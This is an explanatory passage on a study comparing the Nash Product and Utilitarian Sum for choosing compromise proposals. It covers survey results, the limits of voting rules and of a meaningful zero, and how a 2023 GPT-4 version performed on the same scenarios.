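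Participants in the United States chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise. Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. The table covers the scenarios in which the two formulas recommend different proposals, with 216 responses in each of the four conditions.

| Proposal chosen | Numbers only | With charts |
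|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the Nash Product | 54% | 67–76% |
| Favoured by the Utilitarian Sum | 17% | 11–18% |
| The remaining proposal | 29% | 12–16% |

People preferred the Nash Product's choice even when the only chart illustrated the Utilitarian Sum. They also preferred it to the choices of two other formulas, one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum and one that considers only the worst-off group.

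Moore and colleagues did not test any voting rules, but majority voting, pairwise comparison and the Borda rule would all select the unequal proposal in their scenario, because two of the three groups rank it first. The rankings include the first group's preference for the equal proposal, but not the fact that the unequal one would leave that group with almost nothing. If most people would choose the equal proposal here, as the overall results suggest, they are relying on information that none of the three rules uses.

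The Nash Product cannot simply replace the voting rules for moral theories, because it needs a meaningful zero as well as magnitudes. If every group in the scenario received an extra $100 whichever proposal was chosen, the unequal proposal would have the larger product, even though the differences between the proposals would be the same. The current price is a natural zero when the proposals make a medical visit cheaper. Many moral theories have no obvious zero, and a designer's choice of one could change the result.

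The study's scenarios also exaggerate how often the formulas conflict. When Moore and colleagues applied both formulas to existing data, the two gave different results in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine. People's preferences about dividing money between groups also may not carry over to moral theories, which have no claim to fair treatment.

Finally, the researchers gave the scenarios to several language models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 also favoured the Nash Product when the formulas disagreed. But in one of the two sets of scenarios, it often failed to choose the right proposal even when both formulas recommended the same one. It did better than chance there only when the prompt described how to calculate the Nash Product. These results are a poor guide to current models, but the test is still useful to a developer who wants a model to propose compromises. The developer can first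 check whether the model picks the option that every plausible rule recommends, then check which rule it follows when they disagree.
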